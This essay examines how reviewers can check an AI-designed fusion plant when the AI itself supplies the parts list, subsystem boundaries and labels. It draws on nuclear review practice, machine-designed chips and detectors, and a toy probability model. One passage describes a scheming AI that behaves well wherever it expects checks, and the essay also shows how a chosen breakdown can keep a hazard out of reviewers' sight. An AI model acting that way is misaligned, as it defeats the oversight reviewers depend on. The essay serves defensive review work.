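# Reviewing a new kind of design when only its AI designer has named the parts

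## What do reviewers rely on when they check a design part by part?

In a design review, reviewers who did not produce the design formally check whether a proposed machine or plant will work and is safe, usually before anyone builds it. Nobody can hold a whole power station in mind at once, so engineers divide it into subsystems, which are groups of elements (coils, valves, control routines) that one team reviews together under one name. This division is called a breakdown. When a profession has built or studied many plants of one type, its members come to share a standard breakdown, which reviewers know before they open the designer's documents.

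If an AI system designs a kind of plant that nobody has built, there may be no standard breakdown of its parts, which leaves reviewers with only the AI's own. Fusion power is a useful example because it is only partly familiar. Engineers have a fairly settled way of dividing up the tokamak, a fusion machine that holds hot fuel in a ring with magnetic fields. They have less precedent for dividing up other kinds of fusion machine, and nobody has yet run a commercial fusion plant of any kind.

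### What a standard breakdown gives the reviewer

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first issued its manual for staff who review fission plants. A later draft, the *Standard Review Plan* (1996), assigns each area of review to one technical branch, identifies the other branches that must help, and gives the criteria for accepting a design. Those criteria typically record solutions that NRC staff accepted in the past. An applicant may propose something else, but should expect a longer review and more questions. The 1981 revision added new positions from the action plan that followed the Three Mile Island accident. A reviewer of a reactor's cooling system therefore starts with decades of experience of problems in earlier cooling systems.

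Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2014), applicants must also identify where their design differs from the criteria and explain why the alternative is acceptable. An honest and careful applicant therefore tells reviewers about each departure.

Fusion engineers work in much the same way. ITER is an experimental tokamak under construction in southern France, and its engineers divide it using a five-level hierarchy called the "plant breakdown structure" (Rueda, *Key Components in ITER*). According to *Design Review Procedure* (Guigon, 2013), the project holds its reviews system by system, mostly near the top of that hierarchy. At the conceptual review, the panel checks, among other things, that the design team has established the system's boundaries. The layout and interfaces should be fixed by the preliminary review, so the boundaries are in place well before the final review, which covers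 the complete detailed design.

ITER's reviewers still depend on the design side for a good deal. The design developer proposes the chair of a review, though the chair must not be working on the system. The head of the directorate responsible for the system defines the scope, in agreement with the head of central engineering, and the design side supplies the documents. The panel's own contribution is mostly knowledge of what such a system should contain and how it tends to go wrong.

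Federici, Casci and colleagues (2026), in *The role and distinctive features of ITER*, describe the main systems of the machine and the engineering problems they bring. In simplified form, and with the fuel-breeding blanket that a power plant would need, a conventional tokamak looks like this:

| Subsystem | What it does | What reviewers know to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | Confine and shape the plasma (the hot, electrically charged fuel) | Very large forces; sudden loss of superconductivity |
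| Vacuum vessel | Encloses the plasma; water between its two walls cools and shields | Neutrons that stream out through openings |
| Blanket | Absorbs heat and neutrons; breeds tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, as fuel | Bursts of heat from plasma instabilities |
| Fuel cycle | Supplies fuel and processes the exhaust | Tritium that escapes or builds up in the walls |
| Heat removal | Carries heat away from the vessel and the parts inside it | Damage to water-cooled parts |
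| Control | Holds the plasma in position and limits instabilities | Disruptions, in which the plasma collapses and loads the structure |

Engineers learned some of what is in the right-hand column from problems with earlier machines. Two tokamaks, TFTR in the United States and JET in Britain, had carbon surfaces facing the plasma, and the carbon retained unacceptable amounts of tritium. JET's operators refitted the machine with beryllium and tungsten between 2009 and 2011. A reviewer who now sees carbon on the wall of a tokamak knows to ask about tritium retention, even if the designer has written nothing about it.

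The same background knowledge lets a reviewer notice a gap. The summary table of ITER's main systems in Federici and colleagues' chapter has nine headings, none of them for cooling water or power supplies. ITER's *Design Requirements and Guidelines Level 2* (2001) has 24, with a chapter for each of those two. The omission from the table is innocent, since the chapter describes the cooling water system a few pages earlier. Any fusion engineer would notice it at once because they already know that a tokamak needs cooling. A reviewer of an unfamiliar machine lacks that kind of knowledge.

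### Without the standard breakdown

Reviewers of a new kind of design are left with drawings, some simulations, and the designer's names and explanations. The drawings show where things are, but not why they are there or which of them matter. A simulation can show how the plant behaves, but only for the effects that its builder included. The names and explanations let a team divide up this material and review it, and in this case the AI wrote them.

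Regulators have begun to prepare for plants that have no common design, though with human designers in mind. In February 2026 the NRC proposed a rule for fusion machines that covers tokamaks and several very different types. The rule would set safety standards, such as limits on radiation dose, rather than specific design requirements, and would require each applicant to describe its machine (Foley Hoag, *Fusion Update*, 2026). The NRC was still working on the final version in August, according to the National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026).

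The NRC's new licensing route for advanced fission reactors relies more heavily on the applicant. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, reports that it makes probabilistic risk assessment, an estimate of how likely various failures are and how much harm they would do, central to deciding which equipment counts as safety-related. Applicants propose their own risk measures and methods, and the NRC expects the assessment to cover risks from novel fuels, coolants and configurations. This is a sensible way to handle varied designs, but the less a plant resembles its predecessors, the more of the review starts from the applicant's own account. If an AI designed the plant, much of that account may come from the AI.

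### List, boundaries and labels

A reviewer can depend on the designer for the list of elements, the boundaries between subsystems, or the labels. An error in each has a different effect, but the three are easy to confuse because they normally come in one document.

A reviewer who depends on the designer's list of parts cannot tell what else should be on it. ITER's *Magnets Systems Including Vessel Coils* describes a magnet system that includes clamps between coils and an extensive set of feeders, which bring in current and coolant from outside. Someone who knows tokamak magnets will look for the feeders, but a reviewer of an unfamiliar plant may not know to look for any such part. Nothing in the list would show that a part was missing, or whether the designer had forgotten it or hidden it.

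Boundaries determine which elements belong to which subsystem, and even in a conventional plant engineers have some freedom about where to draw them. ITER's 27 coils for controlling instabilities at the edge of the plasma sit on the inner surface of the vacuum vessel, but the engineers count them as magnets. In the 2001 requirements, the magnet system also includes part of plasma control. Each choice affects which team sees a problem, though neither is wrong.

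The parts of a design affect one another through heat, force, current, radiation and data. These effects are called couplings, and some of them cross the boundaries between parts. If the documentation declares such a coupling, it is an interface and somebody can check it. If the documentation omits it, each team may assume that the problem belongs to another. Such crossings are hard to avoid. The coolant in a fusion plant, for example, has to collect heat from the first wall (the surface facing the plasma), the blanket, the radiation shield and the vacuum vessel, according to *Converting energy from fusion into useful forms* (2014). Any boundary around "cooling" cuts across those four, so whoever draws the boundaries has some control over where the checking happens.

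Labels are the names of subsystems and the explanations of what they are for. An AI-designed plant might have a thick layer of lithium compound around the plasma. If the AI labels it a "radiation shield", reviewers will ask how many neutrons get through. If it labels the same layer a "breeding blanket", they will also ask how much tritium forms there and where it goes. Even if "radiation shield" is accurate, reviewers might not ask about the tritium.

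A reviewer with a complete list of the design's elements can group them into different subsystems and test whether each label describes what its subsystem does. If an element is missing from the list, neither check will reveal it. For safety, relying on the designer for the list is therefore worse than relying on it for the boundaries or labels, although a complete list of ten thousand unexplained elements would not help a reviewer much either.

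### Novelty comes in degrees

Even the conventional tokamak is partly new. Federici and colleagues point out that nobody has built or tested a breeding blanket for fusion. The blanket has a recognised name and place in the breakdown, but reviewers have no operating history from which to learn how it fails. Many of ITER's systems are also the first of their kind.

An unfamiliar machine may still contain much that reviewers recognise. The main functional systems of a tokamak also appear in most non-tokamak concepts, according to *Long-Term Research & Design Strategies for Fusion Energy Materials* (2023). A plant that runs on deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen in most fusion designs, still needs ways to breed tritium, turn heat into electricity and handle exhaust. Inertial fusion machines inject small fuel pellets into a chamber and have no magnet coils, but *Converting energy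 from fusion into useful forms* describes a broadly similar layout for them, with a blanket and shielding.

A reviewer without a standard list of parts may still have a list of functions, and can ask, for example, which elements breed the tritium. This helps a lot, but it doesn't replace knowledge of how familiar parts fail. If a single metal lattice confines the plasma, carries the coolant and breeds the fuel, reviewers can learn little about how it breaks from experience with separate magnets, pipes and blankets. A design is genuinely novel if either the whole design or the parts that matter to safety have no standard breakdown into components. A plant with one such lattice could therefore qualify even if its steam turbine is ordinary. Some machine-designed circuits and antennas already have no familiar breakdown at all.

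### A truthful designer and an unasked question

All this can be a problem even when the AI doesn't lie or make mistakes. In 2020 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend), described such a case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined future language model, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator for a home garage. The generator works exactly as advertised. The user shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. The user never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompts it to mention this. Eventually other people work it out, and because the plans can't be recalled, anyone can then build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

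Wentworth concluded that a system is not safe if its safety relies on a human asking the right questions. He compared AI with a table saw. Leaving safety to the operator usually works for a table saw because it is fairly obvious how the saw can hurt someone. But the main reason to want a powerful AI is to use it on problems too complicated for people, and people are likely to miss the dangers in those problems.

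A standard breakdown is largely a set of questions that other people have already thought of, so Wentworth's worry applies directly to a review that lacks one. But the bomb question also shows a limit of any part-by-part review. It concerns the generator as a whole, so a panel could methodically check the magnets, the vessel and the fuel cycle without anyone raising it.

Wentworth compared hazards to dice. If the designers of an AI system deal with a hazard, the die rolls once, but if they leave it to users, it rolls at every use and sooner or later comes up badly. One commenter on the scenario thought that Wentworth had overstated his case, because the rolls might become rarer and rarer, so that their total number stays limited. The commenter argued that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries because people learn how accidents happen, take more care, and build tools to help,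 as programmers have with debuggers and type systems. The commenter accepted that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thought it fine to rely on people for some of it in the short term.

The reply is partly right, since debuggers work on programs that nobody has seen before and similar tools could help with unfamiliar plants. But much of the learning it relies on comes from repetition. The NRC's criteria grew out of years of work on one family of reactors, and some were written after an accident. The first plant of a new kind has no such history, and in Wentworth's story nobody gets a chance to learn from the first mistake.

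### Is checking easier than designing?

That exchange is part of a broader dispute over whether people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Some expect that they can, because checking an AI's work will generally be easier than producing it. Others, including Wentworth, doubt that checking will be easier when the work's faults are hard to see.

In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it, for instance how an AI behaves on tasks that people can check. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good work, and Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. His essay is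 about research, but engineers also rely on evidence about the process when they accept a design's breakdown into parts because they know the firm that drew it up.

He also thinks the difficulty depends on the kind of work. It is lowest where progress can be measured as a number. It is moderate in ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics can settle many questions, and he is fairly optimistic there. It is highest in what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, and where their record is poor. A fusion plant raises all three kinds of question. Net electrical output is a number, and engineers can test a magnet. Whether a breakdown of the plant into parts has left out a hazard looks more like a conceptual question, because it may take an accident to settle it.

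Carlsmith considers breaking an evaluation into smaller tasks, as engineers do when they review a design by subsystem. He is unsure how far this can go. He suggests that a giant team of average online crowd workers would be badly placed to judge new work in string theory, even if somebody split the job into many pieces. The comparison is harsh, since engineers know far more about power plants than crowd workers do about string theory, but engineers face an added difficulty if the designer has also chosen the pieces.

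An AI that is "scheming", which roughly means seeking power while hiding its aims, could behave well wherever it expects people to check. That would make much of the process-focused evidence unreliable, and Carlsmith argues that evaluation of the output would then have to compensate. Reviewers who suspect such a designer would have to judge the plant on evidence from the plant itself, and treat the AI's parts list, boundaries and labels as unverified claims.

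## Do machine-made designs without a familiar breakdown already exist?

Computers have already produced some designs that engineers could not divide into familiar parts, and people have built a few of them. These designs are for chips, antennas and scientific instruments rather than power plants. People later worked out why some of these designs performed well, but this could take months, and sometimes they had to simplify the design first.

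The best-known early example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described in 1996. It distinguished a low tone from a high one. Thompson produced it with a genetic algorithm, a program that tries many random designs, keeps the better ones and varies them over thousands of rounds. The program scored each design on a real programmable chip, whose connections software can change, so the designs it kept could use any physical property of the chip that happened to help.

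The final circuit worked without a clock, the timing signal that most digital circuits depend on. Thompson then fixed cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. A few had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed them. They were coupled to the rest of the circuit in a way that no wiring diagram would show, so a reviewer with only the diagram would have dismissed them as unnecessary. The circuit also worked less well in a different part of the same chip. Few engineers would accept a product that sensitive to its position, so Thompson's circuit is better evidence that hidden couplings can arise than that useful machines will contain many of them.

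### Radio chips designed backwards

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University designs chips for wireless communication. Engineers typically design the metal structures on such a chip by choosing a layout of basic functional elements and then tuning it, according to the abstract of *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*. The group instead starts from the performance it wants and searches for a layout that provides it (Princeton University, 2025). For antennas, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, optimise a surface that is divided into small pieces and can take almost any shape. *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), a Princeton thesis, applies a genetic algorithm to a similar grid of pixels on a chip.

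A reviewer could list every pixel in one of these structures and learn very little, because a single pixel has no function by itself. Sengupta said of the structures in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". The group had some of its chips manufactured, and Live Science reports that they outperformed existing designs.

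Despite that remark, the engineers know what each structure is for, since they specified it. They also know its ports, where signals enter and leave, and can measure how much of a signal entering at one port comes out at another. But they can't say which bit of metal does what. If the chip malfunctioned at a frequency nobody had tested, they would have no particular part to suspect.

Human designs can be obscure too. Live Science describes the established chip templates as ones that no one understands. But when a template has been used in many products, reviewers can consult its record of faults even if there is little theory behind it, and they have no such record for a new pattern of pixels.

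### What chip designers expect

Some people in the industry think that reviewers will meet more designs like this. In the position paper *Academia x Industry*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), chip designers and researchers from Meta, New York University and Stanford, consider what happens if engineers reward an AI agent only for correct function, or for low power, high performance and small area. The agent is then free to depart from patterns that people recognise. One advantage is that it may find layouts that no engineer would have thought of. But reviewers of a human design can trace its rationale, compare it with known layouts and draw on years of experience, and Lee and colleagues argue that these methods fail when a working design follows no recognisable pattern.

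They add that the chip industry has not yet faced the resulting questions of trust on a large scale. So their paper is good evidence that experienced designers take the problem seriously, but weak evidence that the problem is already common.

Lee and colleagues also report that students and designers sometimes can't explain why an AI's solution works. The solution may still be an ordinary one that the person who asked for it hasn't studied, in which case an experienced reviewer could explain it. They have also seen many cases in which AI generated both a design and its tests, contrary to the long-standing practice of keeping the two separate. A mistaken assumption in the design could then carry over into the tests.

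Chip designers have some unusually strong checks. They can prove mathematically that a transformed circuit still does what the original did, and design-rule checks give a yes or no on whether a layout meets the factory's requirements. Neither requires anyone to recognise the layout. A fusion plant would also have to pass many tests, but nobody can prove mathematically that a whole plant does what its specification requires, let alone that it does nothing else.

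### Detectors that took months to explain

Gravitational-wave detectors are more like a power plant: large machines whose parts strongly affect one another. Each of the two LIGO detectors in the United States sends laser light back and forth along a pair of four-kilometre arms. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Physicists have a settled way of dividing up such a detector, with names for the arm cavities, the mirrors that recycle light, and the cavity that filters out some of the quantum noise.

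*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for new detector layouts rather than better settings for the existing one. The search began with a grid of cells, each with four mirrors around either a beam splitter, which divides a beam of light, or a device that routes light differently depending on its direction. Software can adjust how much light each mirror transmits, and a mirror that transmits all of it is effectively absent. A single list of numbers, up to 463 for a five-by-five grid, can therefore describe very different machines, including Voyager, a planned successor to today's LIGO.

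Their program, Urania, started with thousands of candidates, improved many in parallel, and removed elements that had no effect on sensitivity. The search took about 1.5 million processor hours. For a fair comparison, the team also optimised more than 50 settings of Voyager for each scientific target, so a better score had to come from a better layout. According to the paper's text, 50 designs beat this baseline, although the totals for its four targets add up to 59.

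The gains were large, at least in simulation. For the signal that follows a merger of two neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. The number of events within a detector's range grows roughly with the cube of its sensitivity, so the design could detect almost 70 times as many of these signals. For supernovae, the average gain was 1.6 times.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari says that people could not comprehend the AI's first outputs. The researchers cleaned up the results but still needed months to understand one design, which included a three-kilometre ring that circulated light before detection. They concluded that the design probably relied on principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

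In the paper, Krenn and colleagues explain three of the 50 or 59 designs in detail. They studied several more and found some common strategies, so they partly understand more than three. Still, when the journal version came out in 2025, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light wrote in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* that many of the program's tricks were still completely alien to the researchers.

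The three explanations show that the designs use ordinary lasers, mirrors and beam splitters in unfamiliar roles. In LIGO, one mirror recycles laser power and another recycles the signal. In an arrangement that most of the studied designs share, the beam splitter at the corner does both. A reviewer working from LIGO's parts list would not find the two recycling mirrors and might conclude that the design was incomplete.

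The team also gave up half the sensitivity of the neutron-star detector to get a simpler version that they can explain. The original has the record score. If the same thing happened with a power plant, reviewers would need to make sure that the design they understood was the one somebody intended to build.

### How much does the explanation matter?

Perhaps people don't need to understand a design if they can test it. One of Krenn's other programs, PyTheus, proposed an experiment to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, so that they would share a single quantum state. Krenn told Quanta Magazine he had been convinced it must be wrong, because it looked nothing like the version physicists had used since the 1990s. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work. In December 2024 a team in China built the experiment and got the intended result.

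Machine-made designs can also become easier to understand as the tools improve. Krenn and his colleagues needed days or weeks to interpret the output of MELVIN, an early program for designing quantum experiments. They could understand the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately, according to Scientific American. So some of the difficulty comes from how a program represents its designs, which engineers can change.

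These are real successes, but the entanglement test only had to show whether the particles ended up entangled. Safety reviewers also have to find out what else a machine does, and the detector project shows that a design can score well and still have serious flaws. When Krenn and colleagues scored candidates at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania found designs with very narrow peaks in sensitivity at exactly the frequencies being scored. The researchers dealt with this by scoring more frequencies.

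Thermal noise caused a bigger problem. The main search aimed to reduce quantum noise and certain kinds of laser noise, and the team discovered that some designs had unacceptably high thermal noise only after simplifying them. They repeated the optimisation with a minimum path length of five metres instead of ten centimetres, because longer cavities allow a wider beam, which reduces the noise. Although the layout was new, they knew to check for thermal noise because it appears in the noise budget of every modern detector.

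That list still has unchecked items. In Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, Adhikari's laboratory names several effects that the search did not cover, including noise from the controls that keep the mirrors aligned, and instabilities in which light and mirror movements reinforce each other. Some beam splitters would also need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1%, while other parts can vary by 10% with little effect. A reviewer could not tell from a parts list alone which parts need that precision.

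More recent work uses a similar score. In *ADAPT for Science* (2026), a multi-agent system searches for interferometer designs, and a simulator rates each one on quantum noise and two types of laser noise at 100 frequencies. The sensitivity formula has no term for thermal noise.

### Many AI designs look ordinary

Other AI systems produce designs that any specialist would recognise. In April 2026 Charles Young, a physicist at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, asked Anthropic's Claude to propose a particle detector for the Future Circular Collider, which physicists hope to build near Geneva. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) gives Claude's first proposal, made before Young offered any guidance. The design includes a vertex detector, trackers, two calorimeters (which measure energy), a solenoid magnet, a muon system and a luminosity monitor.

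This is the standard breakdown for a collider detector. Several of Claude's choices also match published concepts for the same collider. One concept uses a drift chamber as its main tracker, another uses a calorimeter filled with liquefied noble gas, and others use a calorimeter of steel and scintillator. Claude's proposal combines all three. Young then questioned the proposal subsystem by subsystem, and several technologies changed, but the revised detector still fits the standard breakdown.

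This is only one dialogue, and a physicist who works through the standard subsystems in order will tend to preserve them. Claude also had no web access, and nobody ran a full simulation of the result. Even so, the contrast with Urania makes sense. Claude learned from human-written documents that contain the standard breakdown, while Urania gained nothing by finding a layout that a physicist would recognise. Klimesch's *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* describes the biases of AI-based design methods as distinct from those of human experts, which seems right for optimisers like Urania but less so for a language model.

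An AI that designs a power plant might use a language model to run optimisers and write up the results. Familiar headings in its documents would then be poor evidence that the plant has a familiar layout.

We can also expect familiar parts because whoever builds the plant needs pumps, valves, steel and cable that they can buy or make. Krenn and colleagues restricted even Urania to values they considered feasible for Voyager, such as suspended masses of no more than 200 kilograms, and they think most of the designs could go into the existing LIGO sites without extreme changes.

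This argument is strong for components but weaker for how they fit together. Urania used only known types of optical element, and its designs still took months to explain. Manufacturing limits also vary widely. A chip factory can produce almost any pattern that satisfies its design rules, so the need to be manufacturable did little to keep Sengupta's structures recognisable. 3D-printed metal parts could give a plant designer some of the same freedom.

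### Which parts of a plant would be unfamiliar?

Reviewers of a fusion plant designed by an AI should expect to recognise its main functions and most of its catalogue equipment, such as turbines, transformers and pumps. They have much less reason to expect the AI to have divided those functions among components in a standard way. One structure might take the place of several, as one beam splitter replaced two of LIGO's mirrors.

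The inside of an individual component may also be unfamiliar. An optimiser could shape a network of cooling channels as freely as Sengupta's group shapes metal on a chip. This is less worrying if the component has clear connections to the rest of the plant, because engineers can put it on a test rig and measure what goes in and out. But Thompson's stray cells affected his circuit without using its wiring, and a rig that measures only the declared connections could miss a similar effect.

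Control software may be hard to separate from the hardware too. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) proposes to optimise a detector's hardware together with the software that interprets its data. If an AI did the same with a plant's magnets and control system, the magnets might be safe only with one version of the software. A team that reviewed the magnets and the control system separately could approve both without noticing this dependence.

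All three kinds of unfamiliarity are most likely near the plasma, where space is tight and a designer gains most by making one part do several jobs. Reviewers would probably know the turbine hall well and be least familiar with this area, which is the most hazardous part of the plant because it contains most of the neutrons and much of the tritium.

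## How does choosing the names and boundaries decide what gets checked?

Suppose reviewers receive the documents for a fusion plant whose innermost parts follow no standard layout. The AI that designed the plant has divided those parts into subsystems and named them. Before checking begins, the review's managers must decide who reads what, which tests to order, which interfaces to examine and where to spend the most time. They must base these decisions almost entirely on the AI's breakdown.

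In a hypothetical fusion reactor designed by an AI, liquid lithium circulates close to the plasma and breeds tritium, while water cools a steel structure a few centimetres away. Lithium reacts violently with water and gives off hydrogen, so a leak between the two could start a fire or an explosion. Fusion engineers know about this reaction, and the AI has not hidden either liquid.

### From the breakdown to the review plan

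Managers usually assign specialists by subsystem. The NRC's *Certified Design Material and ITAAC Review Guidance*, for example, assigns piping, reactor systems, instrumentation and electrical systems to separate branches. Suppose the AI puts the lithium in a subsystem called "fuel breeding" and the water in one called "structural support". Tritium specialists would review the first and mechanical engineers the second. Both teams could do their work well without anyone asking what happens if the lithium and water meet, because that hazard involves both subsystems.

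The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises US nuclear regulators, described this problem in fission plants in *Systems Analysis of Engineered Safety Systems* (1974). It wrote that designers often left the analysis of systems to separate civil, electrical, mechanical and nuclear teams, coordinated by managers who were responsible for costs and schedules. One of its examples was a large motor that keeps running in a room where the ventilation has failed. Even if an electrical team approved the motor and a ventilation team approved the fans, the motor might still overheat.

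The NRC's *Systems Interactions in Nuclear Power Plants* (1980), a plan for studying these interactions, warned that they cut across every discipline and every branch's area of review. The staff thought the NRC might need a new unit to look for them. The NRC already named secondary branches to help with each part of a review, but someone has to suspect a connection before they can name the right branch.

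Reviewers next decide which tests to run, and they usually base the pass criterion on what the item is for. Engineers would load the "structural support" and measure how far it bends. A hairline leak might hardly affect its strength, so the structure could pass while leaking water next to hot lithium. The label is true, since the structure does hold things up, but it leads reviewers to the wrong criterion. If the label had been "water-cooled barrier next to lithium", they would have tested for leaks first.

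Reviewers examine the interfaces that the AI declares. The AI might declare that the structure carries the weight of the lithium vessel, and engineers would check the bolts. If it doesn't declare that water could reach the lithium, that coupling may have no reviewer.

Undeclared connections between systems have caused trouble even in plants of a well-known type. The NRC's *Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-17* (1989) covers cases where one failure spreads to other systems through a hidden or unexpected dependency. Oak Ridge National Laboratory searched plants' incident reports for such events and sorted them into 23 categories, whose counts total 235. In ten events, fire protection systems degraded safety equipment. In eight, the plant's drains allowed water to flood safety equipment. A drain is easy to leave off a list of interfaces because its purpose isn't to connect safety systems.

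The survey doesn't measure how common hidden couplings are, since it covers only those that caused a reported event. The NRC staff doubted that even an expensive search of a whole plant would find most of them. According to the NRC's *Item A-17*, the agency closed the issue without requiring further broad searches, which had not been cost-effective. It relied instead on narrower measures, such as checks for internal flooding, and on continued study of incidents at operating plants, which isn't yet possible for a new kind of plant.

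Finally, reviewers decide how much attention to give each part based on how bad they think its failure would be. In draft guidance for new reactor types, issued under *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, the NRC tells staff to focus their review of human factors on whatever matters most to risk or safety. This uses limited time sensibly, but staff must estimate the risk before the review has properly begun. A part's name can influence that estimate, since a crack in a "structural support" sounds expensive to repair rather than dangerous.

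For example, when a boiling-water reactor is shut down quickly, water pressure drives control rods into the core, and the displaced water flows into an empty space called the scram discharge volume. If that space already contains water, the rods may not go in. Engineers discovered that a fault in the air supply could leave water there. They had classed the air system as unrelated to safety because they assumed it would always fail safely, with all the air bleeding off, so nobody had analysed a partial loss of air. The electrical supply had an earlier problem of the same kind, because engineers had considered a total loss of voltage but not a voltage that was too low or too high.

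The mistake about severity began with a classification. Aircraft regulators later had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, because Boeing had underestimated how serious a fault in one flight-control function could be.

An element missing from the list goes unchecked at every step. Suppose the AI leaves out a small drain valve between the lithium vessel and a wet sump. The managers then assign nobody to it, order no test of it, identify no interface and make no estimate of what its failure would do.

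Repeated review may not fix omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a paper about specifications written by AI, argues that reviewers who can only challenge what is on the page will remove wrong entries but never restore missing ones. It also reports this pattern in a working system, where wrong entries became rarer with each round of review while the omissions stayed. The result depends on reviewers only removing entries. An engineer who has worked with liquid metals might expect a drain valve, notice that it is missing, and add it to the list. Reviewers will have fewer such expectations for a new kind of design.

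### Old names for new things, and new names for old hazards

A familiar name can mislead when it is given to something new. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence in June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures how the rocket is pointing and moving. The unit's design was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed five times as fast, and a number related to that speed grew too large for the software to store. The unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier.

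The engineers had originally planned to include the real units in full simulations of the flight. In 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins, partly because they considered the units "fully qualified at equipment level". They had tested the units rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 needed. But the units' specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, which was what had changed most, so nobody tested them against it.

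The label wasn't the only reason for this decision. The engineers also worried about the precision and timing of the simulation. The board accepted their arguments as technically valid but thought they had taken a definite risk by treating critical equipment as proven because of its own tests or its record on Ariane 4. It called the review process a contributory factor in the failure. Everyone involved seems to have been honest, and "inertial reference system" was an accurate name.

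Businesses can make a related mistake. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied why established firms fail when new products keep familiar components but change how they fit together. Their evidence comes from makers of the equipment that prints patterns on computer chips, and it concerns commercial failure rather than safety. But a reviewer who knows each component well could easily miss the same sort of change.

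The opposite case is a new name for a familiar hazard. US emissions rules prohibit "defeat devices", which make a vehicle's emission controls less effective in ordinary driving without an accepted reason. Volkswagen's engineers built software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the controls up for it. In a 2006 email quoted in the company's 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, an engineer called a version of this software "the acoustic function". An outsider who saw that name would probably think of engine noise. The example shows how mild a name for a known hazard can be, but because the email was internal, it doesn't prove that the name deceived regulators.

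With a new name, reviewers may miss a check they already know how to make, but if the name is strange enough, they at least know they don't understand it and can ask what it means. When the name is familiar, reviewers think they know what the part is and have a set of tests ready for it, so nothing prompts them to ask. Familiar names are therefore probably more dangerous than new ones in a plant that looks half conventional. An AI trained on human documents will tend to supply familiar names, even if it isn't trying to reassure anyone.

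### A toy example with twelve elements

A toy example, far smaller and simpler than any real plant, shows how much depends on where the boundaries go. A design has twelve elements, which form 66 possible pairs. The designer divides the elements into three subsystems of four. Each subsystem contains six pairs, so 18 pairs lie inside subsystems and the other 48 cross a boundary.

In this example, exactly one pair of parts is dangerous, and the documentation does not declare their coupling. Reviewers check every pair inside a subsystem but no undeclared pair across a boundary. If they check the dangerous pair, they always recognise the danger.

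A designer who chooses the breakdown can always put the two elements in different subsystems, and reviewers will then miss the danger. A designer with no bad intentions could easily do the same, since 8 in 11 possible breakdowns separate any given pair.

If reviewers ignore the supplied boundaries and divide the twelve elements at random, they catch the dangerous pair with probability 18/66, or 3/11, which is about 27%. If they make several independent random breakdowns, the chance that they miss the pair in all of them is 8/11 raised to the number of breakdowns. Five breakdowns give reviewers about an 80% chance of catching the pair, and ten give them about a 96% chance.

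Some hazards need three elements together. Water and lithium give off hydrogen, for instance, but the hydrogen explodes only if something ignites it. If reviewers can recognise a hazard only when all three elements are in one subsystem, they are much less likely to catch it, because only 12 of the 220 possible triples lie inside a subsystem.

| Random breakdowns | Dangerous pair, three subsystems | Dangerous pair, twenty subsystems | Dangerous triple, three subsystems | Element missing from the list |
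|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 23% | 24% | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 40% | 43% | 0% |

The column for twenty subsystems describes a much larger design, divided into equal parts. Each breakdown then has only about a 1 in 20 chance of putting the dangerous pair in the same subsystem. Real plants have more than three subsystems, so this column is a better guide than the more encouraging one for three.

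Reviewers could also plan their breakdowns rather than draw them at random. In the toy design, they could join the twelve elements into six couples and match the couples as in a round-robin tournament. Each round gives three subsystems of four elements, and after five rounds every element has shared a subsystem with every other, so reviewers are certain to catch the dangerous pair. But five breakdowns involve 90 checks of pairs, and there are only 66 pairs, so it would be quicker to check each pair directly. Extra breakdowns save work only if a team can examine a whole subsystem at once, as engineering teams often do.

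The assumptions are unrealistic in both directions. Real couplings often join neighbours, or parts that share a power supply, so an engineer who groups elements with this in mind should do better than chance. An honest designer would probably group them that way too. But real reviewers overlook dangers in front of them, and a plant may have many hazards of different kinds. The percentages are only illustrations, but the zeros in the last column are more reliable, because regrouping a list can't add anything to it.

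### Why the designer need not intend any of this

Approval can favor badly placed boundaries even if the designer never tries to mislead anyone. If 110 designs like the toy one each contain a dangerous pair and are divided into parts at random, reviewers would catch the danger in about 30 and approve the other 80. In all 80, the dangerous pair crosses a boundary.

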